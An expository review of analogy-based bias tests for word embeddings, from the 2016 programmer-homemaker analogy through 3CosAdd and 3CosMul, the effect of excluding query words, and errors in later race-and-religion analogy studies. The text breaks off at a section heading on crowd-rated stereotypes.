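# Analogy-based bias tests for word embeddings: from the programmer-homemaker analogy to query-ranking scores

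## Word vectors and the programmer-homemaker analogy

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, its vector. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, the corpus, by tracking which words occur near each other. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. *Toronto* and *Melbourne*, for example, lie close together because writers use them in much the same kinds of sentence. Developers use these vectors in software for language tasks such as ranking documents and judging the sentiment of a text.

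Differences between word vectors also carry information. In many embeddings, subtracting *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gives a vector whose nearest other word is *queen*. In 2016, researchers at Boston University and Microsoft Research reported that the same arithmetic, applied to *computer programmer*, gives *homemaker*. Researchers then began using analogies to test embeddings for social bias, first with single examples and later with scores computed over many queries.

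### Learning vectors from contexts

The embedding in the 2016 report came from word2vec, a method published in 2013. Its best-studied variant, skip-gram with negative sampling, works through a corpus one word at a time. It pairs the word at the centre of a short window with each neighbour in the window, and adjusts the two vectors so that their inner product goes up. (The inner product of two vectors, written u · v, comes from multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.) It also draws k words at random as sham neighbours and adjusts the vectors so that those inner products go down. For a word w, a real neighbour c and sham neighbours c′, training pushes up the quantity

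log σ(w · c) + k · E[log σ(−w · c′)],

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and E averages over the random draws. Each word has one vector for its appearances at the centre and a second for its appearances as a neighbour. Users generally throw the second set away after training.

That formula doesn't reward analogies. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained skip-gram models on a billion words of news from an internal Google collection and used analogies only to test them. They thought the model's linearity might help, but it can't be the whole explanation because, as they noted, highly non-linear networks also improved at analogies as their training data grew.

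What training does reward is a fit to a statistic of the corpus, pointwise mutual information or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

PMI is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they occur together more often. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that the best possible skip-gram vectors have inner products equal to the PMI minus the constant log k. Real vectors never match this exactly, because a few hundred numbers per word cannot hold all the pairwise statistics of a large vocabulary. It was unclear which compressed version training produces until Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) exactly solved a close approximation of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. Their model learns the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence statistics one after another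 until it has used all its dimensions. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, each of the leading patterns matched a recognisable topic.

### Cosine, unit length and offsets

The usual measure of similarity between two word vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Many users first divide every vector by its own length, so that all vectors have length 1. The cosine is then simply the inner product.

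A toy embedding with three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let the first number run from female contexts (negative) to male contexts (positive), let the second stand for royalty, and let the third stand for whatever all words for people have in common. (The dimensions of a real embedding carry no such labels.)

| Word | Raw vector | At unit length |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 0, 2) | (0.45, 0, 0.89) |
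| woman | (−1, 0, 2) | (−0.45, 0, 0.89) |
| king | (1, 2, 2) | (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |
| queen | (−1, 2, 2) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |

The difference between two word vectors is an offset. In the raw vectors, man − woman and king − queen are both (2, 0, 0), so the four points form a parallelogram and king − man + woman equals *queen* exactly. When the vectors are scaled to unit length, the parallelogram is no longer exact. The same sum gives (−0.56, 0.67, 0.67), which is no word's vector, so the program has to look for the nearest one. The nearest is still *queen*, with a cosine of 0.98, followed by *woman* at 0.77, *king* at 0.64 and *man* at 0.31.

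This procedure is called 3CosAdd. It completes a : b :: c : X by returning the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with b − a + c. Most implementations also exclude the three query words from the possible answers. The method always returns a word, even if the nearest one is far from b − a + c.

### The claim of 2016

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, set two approximate equalities side by side:

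man − woman ≈ king − queen
man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker

They argued that the system produces the offensive analogy the same way it produces the sensible one. Their second example was *father* is to *doctor* as *mother* is to *nurse*.

Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly used a public 300-dimensional word2vec embedding of 3 million English words and phrases, trained on Google News. They remarked that one might have hoped for little gender bias in text written largely by professional journalists. They scaled every vector to unit length and, from the 50,000 most frequent entries, kept the 26,377 lower-case words and phrases with fewer than 20 characters. To check that the bias was not specific to one corpus, they ranked occupation words by how far they lean towards *she* or *he* in this embedding and in one trained with a different method, GloVe, on a web crawl. The two rankings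 agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The researchers also had crowd workers rate longer lists of automatically generated analogies.

*Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* warns that using word embeddings could amplify bias. Word vectors were already used in web search and CV parsing, where their bias could affect decisions about people. The paper gives the example of a search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, where the directory held 127 nearly identical student pages that differed only in the names. An embedding can help such a search, for example by relating *graduate research assistant* to *PhD student*, but it also places computing terms closer to male names than to female ones. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, the search engine would then rank John's higher, making women even harder to find as computer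 scientists.

The example is hypothetical. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not build the search engine or measure any change in its rankings, so the example shows how harm could arise but not how often or how much. They also considered the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, and that society is what needs fixing. They replied that software should at least not make matters worse.

### Why text produces parallelograms

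Suppose someone counts the words that turn up near *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, and finds these (invented) rates per 10,000 neighbouring words:

| Context word | Near man | Near woman | Near king | Near queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beard | 8 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| dress | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| throne | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

*Beard* is eight times as common near *man* as near *woman*, and eight times as common near *king* as near *queen*. For *dress* the ratio is one to four in both pairs, and for *throne* it is one to one. In base-2 logarithms, *man* minus *woman* and *king* minus *queen* both equal (3, −2, 0), so the parallelogram is already in the counts before any embedding is trained. PMI preserves it because the PMI of a context word w with *man*, minus its PMI with *woman*, equals log [p(w | man) / p(w | woman)]. Vectors whose inner products reproduce the PMI values form the same parallelogram.

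The creators of GloVe conjectured in 2014 that an analogy holds when these ratios match for every word in the vocabulary. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved this for skip-gram with negative sampling, provided the vectors fit the PMI values exactly and the neighbour vectors span the whole space.

Their main theorem states the condition in terms of the words in the analogy. It uses a shifted statistic, csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), which under their assumptions determines the distance between two vectors, with a higher csPMI meaning a shorter distance. If *man* and *woman* have the same csPMI as *king* and *queen*, and *man* and *king* the same as *woman* and *queen*, then the opposite sides of the figure have equal length. Allen and Hospedales (2019) objected in *Analogies Explained* that equal opposite sides do not guarantee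 a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The revised theorem also requires the four points to lie in one plane, but a flat figure with equal opposite sides can still cross itself. For example, the pairs (0, 0)→(3, 1) and (1, 1)→(4, 0) satisfy all these conditions, yet their offsets are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The ratio condition does not have this problem, so it is safer to use.

The account holds up reasonably well on real text. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained vectors on Wikipedia and tested them on 14 categories of analogy from a standard test set. Accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more among the pairs in a category (correlation −0.70). Frequency also seemed to matter. Accuracy was 95.4% for common countries and their capitals, which appear together a median of about 3,400 times, but 9.2% for countries and their currencies, which have a median of 19. Rare pairs have noisy statistics,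 and the vectors fit them less well.

None of this explains why ratios in a language should match. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple answer. It models a word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or not and royal or not, and assumes that each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. Flipping one attribute changes one term by an amount that does not depend on the word's other attributes, so the vector moves by the same offset each time. In this model, analogies hold exactly once the embedding has about as many dimensions as there are attributes, whether the attributes have strong or weak effects.

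The structure is also robust. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues added noise and removed 85% of the words, and the remaining analogies still worked well. When they then deleted the co-occurrences of matched pairs, such as *king* with *queen*, from Wikipedia's statistics, accuracy hardly fell. The offset between *man* and *woman* depends on how the two words relate to thousands of others, so it does not need sentences that mention both.

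Two papers from 2026 address the limits of the explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, restate the requirement as discrete attributes that are only weakly correlated. For continuous attributes, such as the time of year, they derive circles and curves instead of parallelograms. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) proves that the most compact exact representation of four items with two yes-or-no features must be a parallelogram. It does not apply this result to word embeddings, which are inexact, and instead attributes their analogies to co-occurrence statistics.

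Allen and Hospedales proposed a rival explanation, based on paraphrase, that has held up less well. In their account, the query works when *king* and *woman* together appear near the same words as *man* and *queen* together. Fournier and Dunbar (2021) tested this in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, using 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs required by the explanation appeared together within a five-word window. For those that did, the supposed paraphrase typically ranked millions of places down a list of candidate pairs ordered by closeness. The corpus was small, but embeddings trained on it still solved analogies at the expected level.

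### What follows for stereotyped pairs

The ratio condition seems very demanding for *computer programmer* and *homemaker*. For an exact parallelogram, *software* would have to be more common near *man* than near *woman* by the same factor that it is more common near *computer programmer* than near *homemaker*. The same would have to hold for *kitchen*, *salary* and every other word, which is hardly credible because the two occupations differ in far more than the gender of the people writers associate with them. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect more than a loose match between man − woman and computer programmer − homemaker.

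The attribute model suggests another explanation for *homemaker*. Subtracting *man* and adding *woman* moves the vector for *computer programmer* to where a word for a programmer in female contexts would be. For *king*, there is a word at the corresponding position. English has no common word for a woman who programs computers, so the search returns the nearest permitted word. On this reading, *homemaker* reflects both a real association between occupations and gender and a gap in the vocabulary. The simulations with missing words do not address this gap, because they show only that the remaining vectors keep their positions, not that the search can find a fourth word that is missing.

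The theory supports a claim about single words more directly. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that, with an exact fit, the component of a word w along the offset man − woman is a multiple of log [p(w | man) / p(w | woman)]. A word leans male in the embedding to the extent that it turns up more readily near *man* than near *woman*. This let them compare the lean that the corpus implies with the lean in vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaged over ten gender pairs (negative numbers are female):

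| Word | Lean implied by corpus | Lean in embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |

Training barely changed the average size of the lean for 200 randomly chosen neutral words (0.125 in the corpus, 0.119 in the embedding), but for 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average rose from 0.253 to 0.450. The comparison depends on assumed values for two of the model's constants, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

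*Doctor* leans slightly female in both columns, yet doctor − nurse has a gender component of about 0.99 towards male, nearly all of which comes from *nurse*. An analogy uses only the difference between two words, so it cannot show which of them carries the bias.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to indirect similarity. Two words can end up close in the embedding because they appear near many of the same words, even if they seldom appear together. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already seen this effect with *nurse*. Writers tend to spell out what is unusual, so *male nurse* is several times more frequent in text than *female nurse*, and counting direct co-occurrences would have wrongly linked *nurse* more strongly with *male*. In the embedding, *nurse* nonetheless lies closer to *female*.

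Several of the assumptions behind these explanations fail in practice, some of them specifically for stereotypes. The attribute model assumes that gender and occupation act independently, but a stereotype is a correlation between the two. Words with several senses also cause problems, because their statistics combine all of those senses. *Man* can also be a verb or an exclamation, and *grandfather*, unlike *grandmother*, is also used as a verb, as in *grandfather a regulation*. The proofs apply to vectors at their original lengths, but the 2016 study rescaled its vectors, which distorts parallelograms, as the toy example showed. The 2018 theorem also assumes that each word's neighbour vector is a scaled copy of its main vector, and that every word in the analogy is equally likely to recur in its own context.

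Fournier and Dunbar report that the offsets of matched pairs tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though they are closer to parallel than the offsets of unmatched pairs. Even *queen* and *king* differ in more than gender. *ICA Lens* (2026) decomposes the input embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B Base, a small language model, into components. The two words share a component for royalty, and *queen* has strong components for *woman* and *female*, but they also differ in components for spelling, such as one for the letter Q.

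### The gender direction and its removal

Because single offsets are noisy, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten of them, including she − he, woman − man and daughter − son. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten, and they called the unit vector in that direction, g, the gender direction. The inner product w · g measures how far a word's vector w extends along g. Their "hard" debiasing method removes this component from every word that should be gender-neutral, replacing w with w − (w · g)g and rescaling the result to length 1. If g is (1, 0, 0) and a word has the vector (0.28, 0, 0.96), the subtraction gives (0, 0, 0.96) and the rescaling gives (0, 0, 1). A further step, equalising, makes the vectors of pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* identical except along g, so that a neutralised word like *babysit* is equally close to both. For the query "*he* is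 to *doctor* as *she* is to what?", the original embedding returned *nurse* and the debiased one returns *physician*. Accuracy on a standard set of ordinary analogies stayed at 57.0%.

The debiasing method needs a list of words that should keep their gender, such as *queen*. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the longer list included *wolf cub* and omitted *godfather*. When they debiased with it, 80.0% of the more strongly gendered stereotyped analogies remained but only 16.5% of the appropriate ones did, roughly the opposite of what was intended. They attributed this to the list, not the projection. They proved that, under an exact fit and their other assumptions, the projection yields vectors equivalent to those from an unbiased corpus. But this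 guarantee requires removing the whole space spanned by the chosen offsets, whereas the 2016 method removes one summary direction, and it requires vectors that have not been rescaled beforehand. It also covers only the word pairs that define the space, so a word made neutral between *man* and *woman* may still lean towards *policeman* over *policewoman*.

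## Asking an embedding to complete one analogy

Anyone who has downloaded an embedding can run a query like the one from 2016 in a few lines of code. The user chooses three words and leaves the fourth blank, as in man : doctor :: woman : X. The program looks up the three vectors, usually scales them to unit length, and scores how well each word in the vocabulary fits the blank. It then removes the three query words, sorts the rest by score and prints the top answer or the top ten. With the Google News vectors, this query can return *gynecologist*, *nurse* or *doctor*, depending on how large a vocabulary the program searches and whether it removes the query words.

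### What the two formulas reward

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, pointed out that for a query a : b :: c : X and unit-length vectors, the 3CosAdd score of a word x gives the same ranking as

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c).

The winner is similar to b and to c and dissimilar to a. Since b and c play the same part, man : doctor :: woman : X and man : woman :: doctor : X are the same query as far as the arithmetic goes. Regrouping the terms for this example gives

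cos(x, doctor) + [cos(x, woman) − cos(x, man)].

The first term measures how close the candidate is to *doctor*, and the bracketed term measures how much closer it is to *woman* than to *man*. The score does not compare *doctor* with *man* or *woman*, so *nurse* can score highest by being near *doctor* and strongly female, whichever of the two *doctor* is closer to.

A sum also lets one large term drown out the others. Levy and Goldberg's example is London : England :: Baghdad : X, where the right answer is *Iraq*. They used vectors that simply list how strongly a word associates with each context, with no training step, and got these cosines:

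| Candidate | With *England* | With *London* | With *Baghdad* | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Iraq* resembles *England* more than *Mosul* does, since both are countries, but those cosines are tiny and the similarity to *Baghdad* settles the sum. Their alternative, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides:

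cos(x, b) · cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + ε),

where ε = 0.001 prevents division by zero. Multiplication makes proportional differences count. *Iraq* has a 58% lead on *England*, which outweighs the smaller leads that *Mosul* has on the other two terms.

Trained embeddings contain negative cosines, which would make the product meaningless, so 3CosMul first replaces each cosine with (cos + 1)/2. This shift makes 3CosMul less effective. For trained vectors, Levy and Goldberg report 3CosMul scores of 0.736 for *Iraq* and 0.691 for *Mosul*, but those scores use the raw cosines. After the shift, the scores are 0.831 for *Iraq* and 0.868 for *Mosul*, so the wrong answer, *Mosul*, still ranks first. The overall results are consistent with this. On the Google analogy set, which has about 19,500 questions in 14 categories such as capitals, plurals and family words, 3CosMul raised accuracy from 45.05% to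 68.24% for the untrained vectors but only from 62.70% to 66.72% for the trained ones.

Levy and Goldberg also scored candidates only by how close the offset from c to x is to parallel with the offset from a to b. Accuracy for the trained vectors dropped to 14.51%. For man : woman :: king : X, this formula tends to return feminine words unrelated to royalty. Most of 3CosAdd's success therefore depends on the answer already being close to one of the query words.

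### The answers that the code rules out

Input exclusion is as old as the method. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), the paper that introduced word2vec and the Google analogy set, mentions in a parenthesis that the search discards the question words. That did no harm there, because every question in the set has a fourth word that differs from the other three. The original word2vec code, the popular library gensim and the code of Bolukbasi and colleagues all kept the rule. (The Bias Analogy Test, a later score built from many queries, also leaves out one query word.)

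In a bias query the rule removes the very answer that many people would call unbiased. *Doctor* is one of the inputs, so the program cannot return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" whatever the vectors look like. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, changed the code so that it could return any word, and reran the famous queries on the Google News vectors. 3CosAdd and 3CosMul gave identical answers:

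| Query | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : X | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : X | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : X | homemaker | computer programmer |

*Nurse* comes first only for the pronouns. With *man* and *woman*, the top permitted answer is *gynecologist*.

Nissim and colleagues concluded that it is unfair to call an embedding biased for not returning a word that the code excludes. This seems right as a complaint about presentation, because a reader who sees "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" will naturally assume that *doctor* was a possible answer and that *nurse* scored higher.

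Lifting the exclusion also sharply lowers accuracy on ordinary analogies, so it doesn't follow that the embedding is free of bias. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in the preprint of the same paper, report that accuracy on the Google set fell from 0.74 to 0.21 for 3CosAdd and from 0.75 to 0.47 for 3CosMul. (The journal version averages over categories and gives 0.71 to 0.21 and 0.73 to 0.45.) Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found a similar drop with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, from 71.85% to 19.42%. Without exclusion, man : king :: woman : X gives *king*, and big : bigger :: cold : X gives *cold*.

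The family category is the most informative about gender because it consists of questions like brother : sister :: grandson : X, where the correct answer is female by definition. The preprint reports 84.58% accuracy on it with exclusion and 32.61% without, so an unconstrained query misses about two thirds of these relations. Such a query can return *king* even when the embedding separates kings from queens, so the answer *doctor* is hardly evidence that the embedding treats doctors as gender-neutral.

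### Why an unconstrained query echoes its input

The regrouped score explains the echo. *Doctor* has a cosine of 1 with itself, so its score is 1 plus its own lean towards *woman*. Another word x overtakes it only if

lean(x) − lean(doctor) > 1 − cos(x, doctor),

where lean(x) stands for cos(x, woman) − cos(x, man). Suppose that *nurse* and *doctor* have a cosine of 0.6 (an invented figure). *Nurse* would then have to lean female by 0.4 more than *doctor* does. That is a lot to ask. When Bolukbasi and colleagues took 327 occupation words in the Google News embedding, the cosine between a word and the gender direction averaged only 0.08 in size. An unconstrained query can therefore return *doctor* from an embedding with a substantial gender bias, and usually will.

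Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derived the general form of this condition. The correct answer scores higher than the word it should pair with only if the agreement between the two offsets exceeds the cosine distance between those two words. They then measured both quantities on the Google News vectors, using a larger test set of forty relations with fifty word pairs each. The offsets agreed to some extent in every relation, but on average too little to exceed the distance. The similarity between the two words of a pair contributed far more to the score than the agreement between offsets.

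Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so adding one moves the query a long way. But the query lands in a region far from every word in the vocabulary, where the starting word is still the nearest. This contradicts Schluter's earlier explanation that the two words of the example pair are so close together that their difference nearly vanishes and the query barely moves.

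Embeddings can still have regular offsets. Fournier and colleagues found that in several popular embeddings, the offsets of matched pairs are more nearly parallel than those of mismatched pairs. They therefore blame the analogy test and recommend dropping it.

A query word can also be the right answer to a factual question, because some words have two senses or two grammatical forms with one spelling. The past tense of *split* is *split*, and the capital of Singapore is Singapore. Nissim and colleagues found that the modified code correctly completes eat : ate :: split : X and Berlin : Germany :: Singapore : X. These successes prove little, though, because code that simply repeated the third word of the query would give the same answers. For beer : drink :: wine : X, the top result was *wine*, when it should have been *drink*.

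### How much of the answer is neighbourhood

When the query words are excluded again, the program returns the best remaining word, which may just be a close neighbour of a query word. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often this happens by running deliberately weakened versions of 3CosAdd on the Google set, using skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. For debug : debugging :: scream : X, one version ignores the first two words and returns the nearest neighbour of *scream*. Another subtracts the offset instead of adding it.

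In Linzen's main embedding, the full method answered 60% of the questions correctly, averaged over categories. Choosing the nearest neighbour alone answered about 24%, but its accuracy varied widely by category. For plurals, it was right 70% of the time, and even moving in the wrong direction gave the right answer 45% of the time. A correct plural is weak evidence for a "plural" direction, because *bananas* lies next to *banana* anyway. When Linzen let the code return input words, it returned the starting word (*scream*, in the example) for 93% of the questions and the second word for another 5%.

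He also reversed the questions. If a relation corresponds to a fixed offset, going from *screaming* to *scream* should be as easy as going from *scream* to *screaming*. But accuracy fell by 11 points on average. It fell from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states, as might be expected because a state has many cities, but it also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals and their countries. Across categories, the change in accuracy correlated with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72), so a good part of what the test measures is how crowded the space is around the answer. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, still lists this dependence on closeness among the known faults of 3CosAdd.

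A bias query can borrow both of Linzen's controls. The neighbours of *doctor* on its own show which answers need no help from gender at all. Swapping *man* and *woman* shows what the gender words contribute. The preprint by Nissim and colleagues prints the top ten in both directions for the Google News vectors, with inputs allowed:

| Rank | man : doctor :: woman : X | woman : doctor :: man : X |
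|---|---|---|
| 1 | doctor | doctor |
| 2 | gynecologist | physician |
| 3 | nurse | doctors |
| 4 | doctors | surgeon |
| 5 | physician | dentist |
| 6 | pediatrician | cardiologist |
| 7 | nurse practitioner | neurologist |
| 8 | obstetrician | neurosurgeon |
| 9 | ob gyn | urologist |
| 10 | midwife | Doctor |

These lists show much more about gender than either top answer does, and excluding *doctor* doesn't affect the comparison. In the additive form of the score, a candidate's closeness to *doctor* counts equally in both directions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it and leaves twice the candidate's own gender lean. The two columns in effect rank the words near *doctor* twice, first favouring words that lean female and then words that lean male. Nursing and midwifery appear in the female-leaning column, and surgery, cardiology and neurology in the male-leaning one.

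Some of the differences are not stereotypes. Gynecologists and obstetricians treat women, whatever the doctor's gender. Nissim and colleagues remark that the query does not specify whether the relation concerns the practitioner or the patient. The same vectors complete man : doctor :: dog : X with *veterinarian*, where the dog is the patient.

Reversal also reveals a fault that Bolukbasi and colleagues described in an appendix to their 2016 paper. When the input word is excluded as an answer, 3CosAdd often returns a very similar word, and in most such cases it produces two opposing analogies. For example, it might complete *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to X with *physician*, and *he* is to *physician* as *she* is to X with *doctor*. At most one of these could express a difference in gender, and probably neither does. This was one reason they devised a different formula, which searches for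 pairs of words and limits the distance between them.

### Choosing the question and choosing the answer

Even a perfect formula would leave two choices to the researcher, and a 2019 paper shows how badly they can go wrong. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues extended the 2016 debiasing method from two genders to several races and religions. They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users from the United States and illustrated the bias in it with analogies. As a precaution, they trained five embeddings on the same data and kept only the analogies that appeared in all five. They also ran each analogy backwards and dropped it if the original word was not among the top ten answers.

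The title analogy was nonetheless reversed. According to Nissim and colleagues, who confirmed this with the researchers, the code for the first version swapped two of the query words, running caucasian : criminal :: black : X instead of the intended black : criminal :: caucasian : X. The embedding had returned "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", the opposite of the stereotype. The mistake was easy to miss because the researchers looked through a list of high-ranking answers for a telling one, and a long enough list will usually contain something that fits.

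Two corrected versions followed, with new analogies. Neither makes clear which formula produced them, so Nissim and colleagues tried three and used 3CosAdd, which came closest to the printed results. In the second version, the input word ranked above the reported answer in five of the six examples. The third version was much harder to reproduce. These are the answers it reported, with their average rank across the five embeddings when the program excludes nothing:

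| Query | Reported answer | Average rank | Highest-ranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| asian : laborer :: black : X | landowner | 3.0 | laborer, landowner, fugitive |
| jew : greedy :: muslim : X | powerless | 8.8 | greedy, corrupt, rich |
| muslim : uneducated :: christian : X | intellectually | 16.6 | uneducated, uninformed, idealistic |
| caucasian : hillbilly :: asian : X | suburban | 60.6 | hillbilly, hippy, hick |
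| black : homeless :: caucasian : X | servicemen | 211.6 | homeless, somalis, unemployed |
| christian : familial :: muslim : X | warzone | 7,172 | familial, domestic, marital |

An answer ranked 7,172nd is not evidence of an association, unless some unknown setting in the original code explains the gap. The criticism doesn't apply to the paper's measurements of debiasing, which use average cosine distances rather than analogies. But the analogies became better known than the measurements. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed examples from the paper in the opening speech of its 2019 conference.

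The direction of a query can matter as much as the rank of the answer. The second version paired *black* and *killer* with *asian* and *engineer*. According to the preprint by Nissim and colleagues, in the Reddit vectors *engineer* ranks 7th for black : killer :: asian : X, but *killer* ranks 39th for asian : engineer :: black : X, behind *operator*, *jockey*, *technician* and *welder*. That list also includes *thief*, in 9th place. In the Google News vectors, the same query returns *engineer*, then *electrical engineer* and *mechanical engineer*, and none of the top ten results is an insult.

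Nissim and colleagues also ask why people enter man : doctor :: woman : X and almost never woman : doctor :: man : X. Whoever writes the query usually has a stereotype in mind, and the three chosen words already express half of it. The problem is worse with jew : greedy :: muslim : X, because the query itself contains an ethnic slur and it is hard to think of a harmless reply.

### When no fourth word is correct

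Some analogies have a right answer that anyone can look up, such as *Japan* for Paris : France :: Tokyo : X and *actress* for he : actor :: she : X. The scoring of the Google set relies on such answers, and even a synonym of the expected word is counted as a mistake. The analogy man : computer programmer :: woman : X has no such answer. A researcher who calls *homemaker* biased needs to have an unbiased answer in mind, but papers rarely name one.

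One possible answer is the occupation itself. If *doctor* has no gender, the female counterpart of a doctor is a doctor. Nissim and colleagues favour this reading, and it is surely what a person would want the software to assume. But this answer is nearly useless as a test result, because the method also returns the input word when it fails. They add that if the code excludes the occupation, nobody should ask the question in this form.

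A near-synonym could serve instead. After debiasing, the 2016 embedding completed the query about *he*, *she* and *doctor* with *physician*, which seems desirable, although *physician* is also 5th in the biased list above. *Gynecologist*, which comes before it in that list, arguably reflects a medical fact about patients. Ranking these words by bias requires a human judgement about each one.

It may be better to define the unbiased case by comparing the two directions of the analogy than by choosing a correct fourth word. If swapping *man* and *woman* leaves the order of the neighbours of *doctor* unchanged, the gender words don't affect the ranking. Under 3CosAdd, this happens when the difference between similarity to *woman* and similarity to *man* is the same for all of those neighbours. The definition still requires some judgement, since *obstetrician* would fail it for legitimate reasons,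 but that judgement comes after seeing the results.

A single query is also noisy. In the 2013 word2vec paper, averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Nissim and colleagues suggest a simple check that varies the query word instead. If the bias is in the vectors, it should also show up for close synonyms, so *programmer* should give a similar result to *computer programmer*.

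### What to report

Anyone who publishes a query should state the formula used, since 3CosAdd, 3CosMul and the 2016 pair formula can give different answers to the same question. They should also state which words the program could not return. For most users, the library excluded the input words automatically, and a reader cannot tell this from the answer.

The vocabulary searched can change the answer. In the Google News embedding, *gynecologist* is the 51,839th most frequent entry and *computer programmer* the 57,255th. Bolukbasi and colleagues and Manzini and colleagues both limited their searches to the first 50,000 entries. That limit excludes *gynecologist*, so *nurse* becomes the top permitted answer to man : doctor :: woman : X. It also excludes *computer programmer*, so the programmer query cannot be run. Filters for capital letters, punctuation or phrase length can remove answers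 in the same way, so they also belong in the description of the search.

A paper should list the top ten or so answers in ranked order, showing any excluded input words where they would have ranked. If the text discusses the 13th answer, the list should include at least 13. The paper should also print, alongside this list, the one for the same query with the two group words swapped. The second list helps separate the effect of gender from that of neighbourhood, and it also helps catch mistakes. If the first version of the Manzini paper had printed both lists in full, with the query words above each, someone would probably have noticed that *police* was under the wrong query.

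## Counting stereotyped analogies across many word pairs

With a single query, the researcher can choose the occupation and often the answer as well. Counting many analogies limits that freedom, but someone still has to decide which analogies to count and what makes one stereotyped. Researchers have used crowd workers, a lexical database and fixed multiple-choice questions to decide this. Slovene has separate words for male and female members of most occupations, so the correct answer to a gender analogy is the same occupation's word for the other gender.

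### Generating pairs from *she* and *he*

Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only the words *she* and *he* and had a program search for pairs (x, y) such that *she* is to x as *he* is to y. With a for the vector of *she* and b for that of *he*, the score of a pair is

S(x, y) = cos(a − b, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise.

The cosine is high when the offset between x and y is nearly parallel to the offset between *she* and *he*. The program ranks all pairs by this score and prints the highest-scoring ones, with at most one pair for each x.

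Without the distance limit δ, the formula produces junk. When Bolukbasi and colleagues started from *he* and *she* and fixed the word on the *he* side, the best partner for the vast majority of words was *her*. *Her* is so strongly feminine that gender is the main thing separating it from a randomly chosen word. The limit forces the two words to be related in meaning. For vectors of length 1,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y),

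so the setting δ = 1 admits only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5, which means an angle of at most 60 degrees. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles and about 1.41 apart. A smaller δ gives pairs of near-synonyms, and a larger one gives pairs with a vaguer connection.

An appendix to the 2016 paper compares this formula with the parallelogram method, which looks for pairs whose offset is closest to she − he in length and direction. From each method's top 100 pairs without gender-specific words, it lists the first ten that the other method missed. Most of the parallelogram method's ten pairs have no visible connection to gender, such as *east–west*, *eight–seven* and *unemployment rate–jobless rate*. The new formula's pairs include *volleyball–football*, *nurse–surgeon* and *cupcakes–pizzas*.

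The results also depend on the choice of seed words. Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred *she* and *he* because they are frequent and have fewer other senses than *woman* and *man*. To compare ten seed pairs, they took 100 words that crowd workers had suggested as stereotypically female or male, such as *sewing* and *football*, and sorted each word by which seed in the pair it was closer to. Sorting by *she* and *he* matched the crowd's label for 89% of the words, compared with 83% for *woman* and *man* and 75% for *female* and *male*.

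### Asking people which pairs are stereotypes

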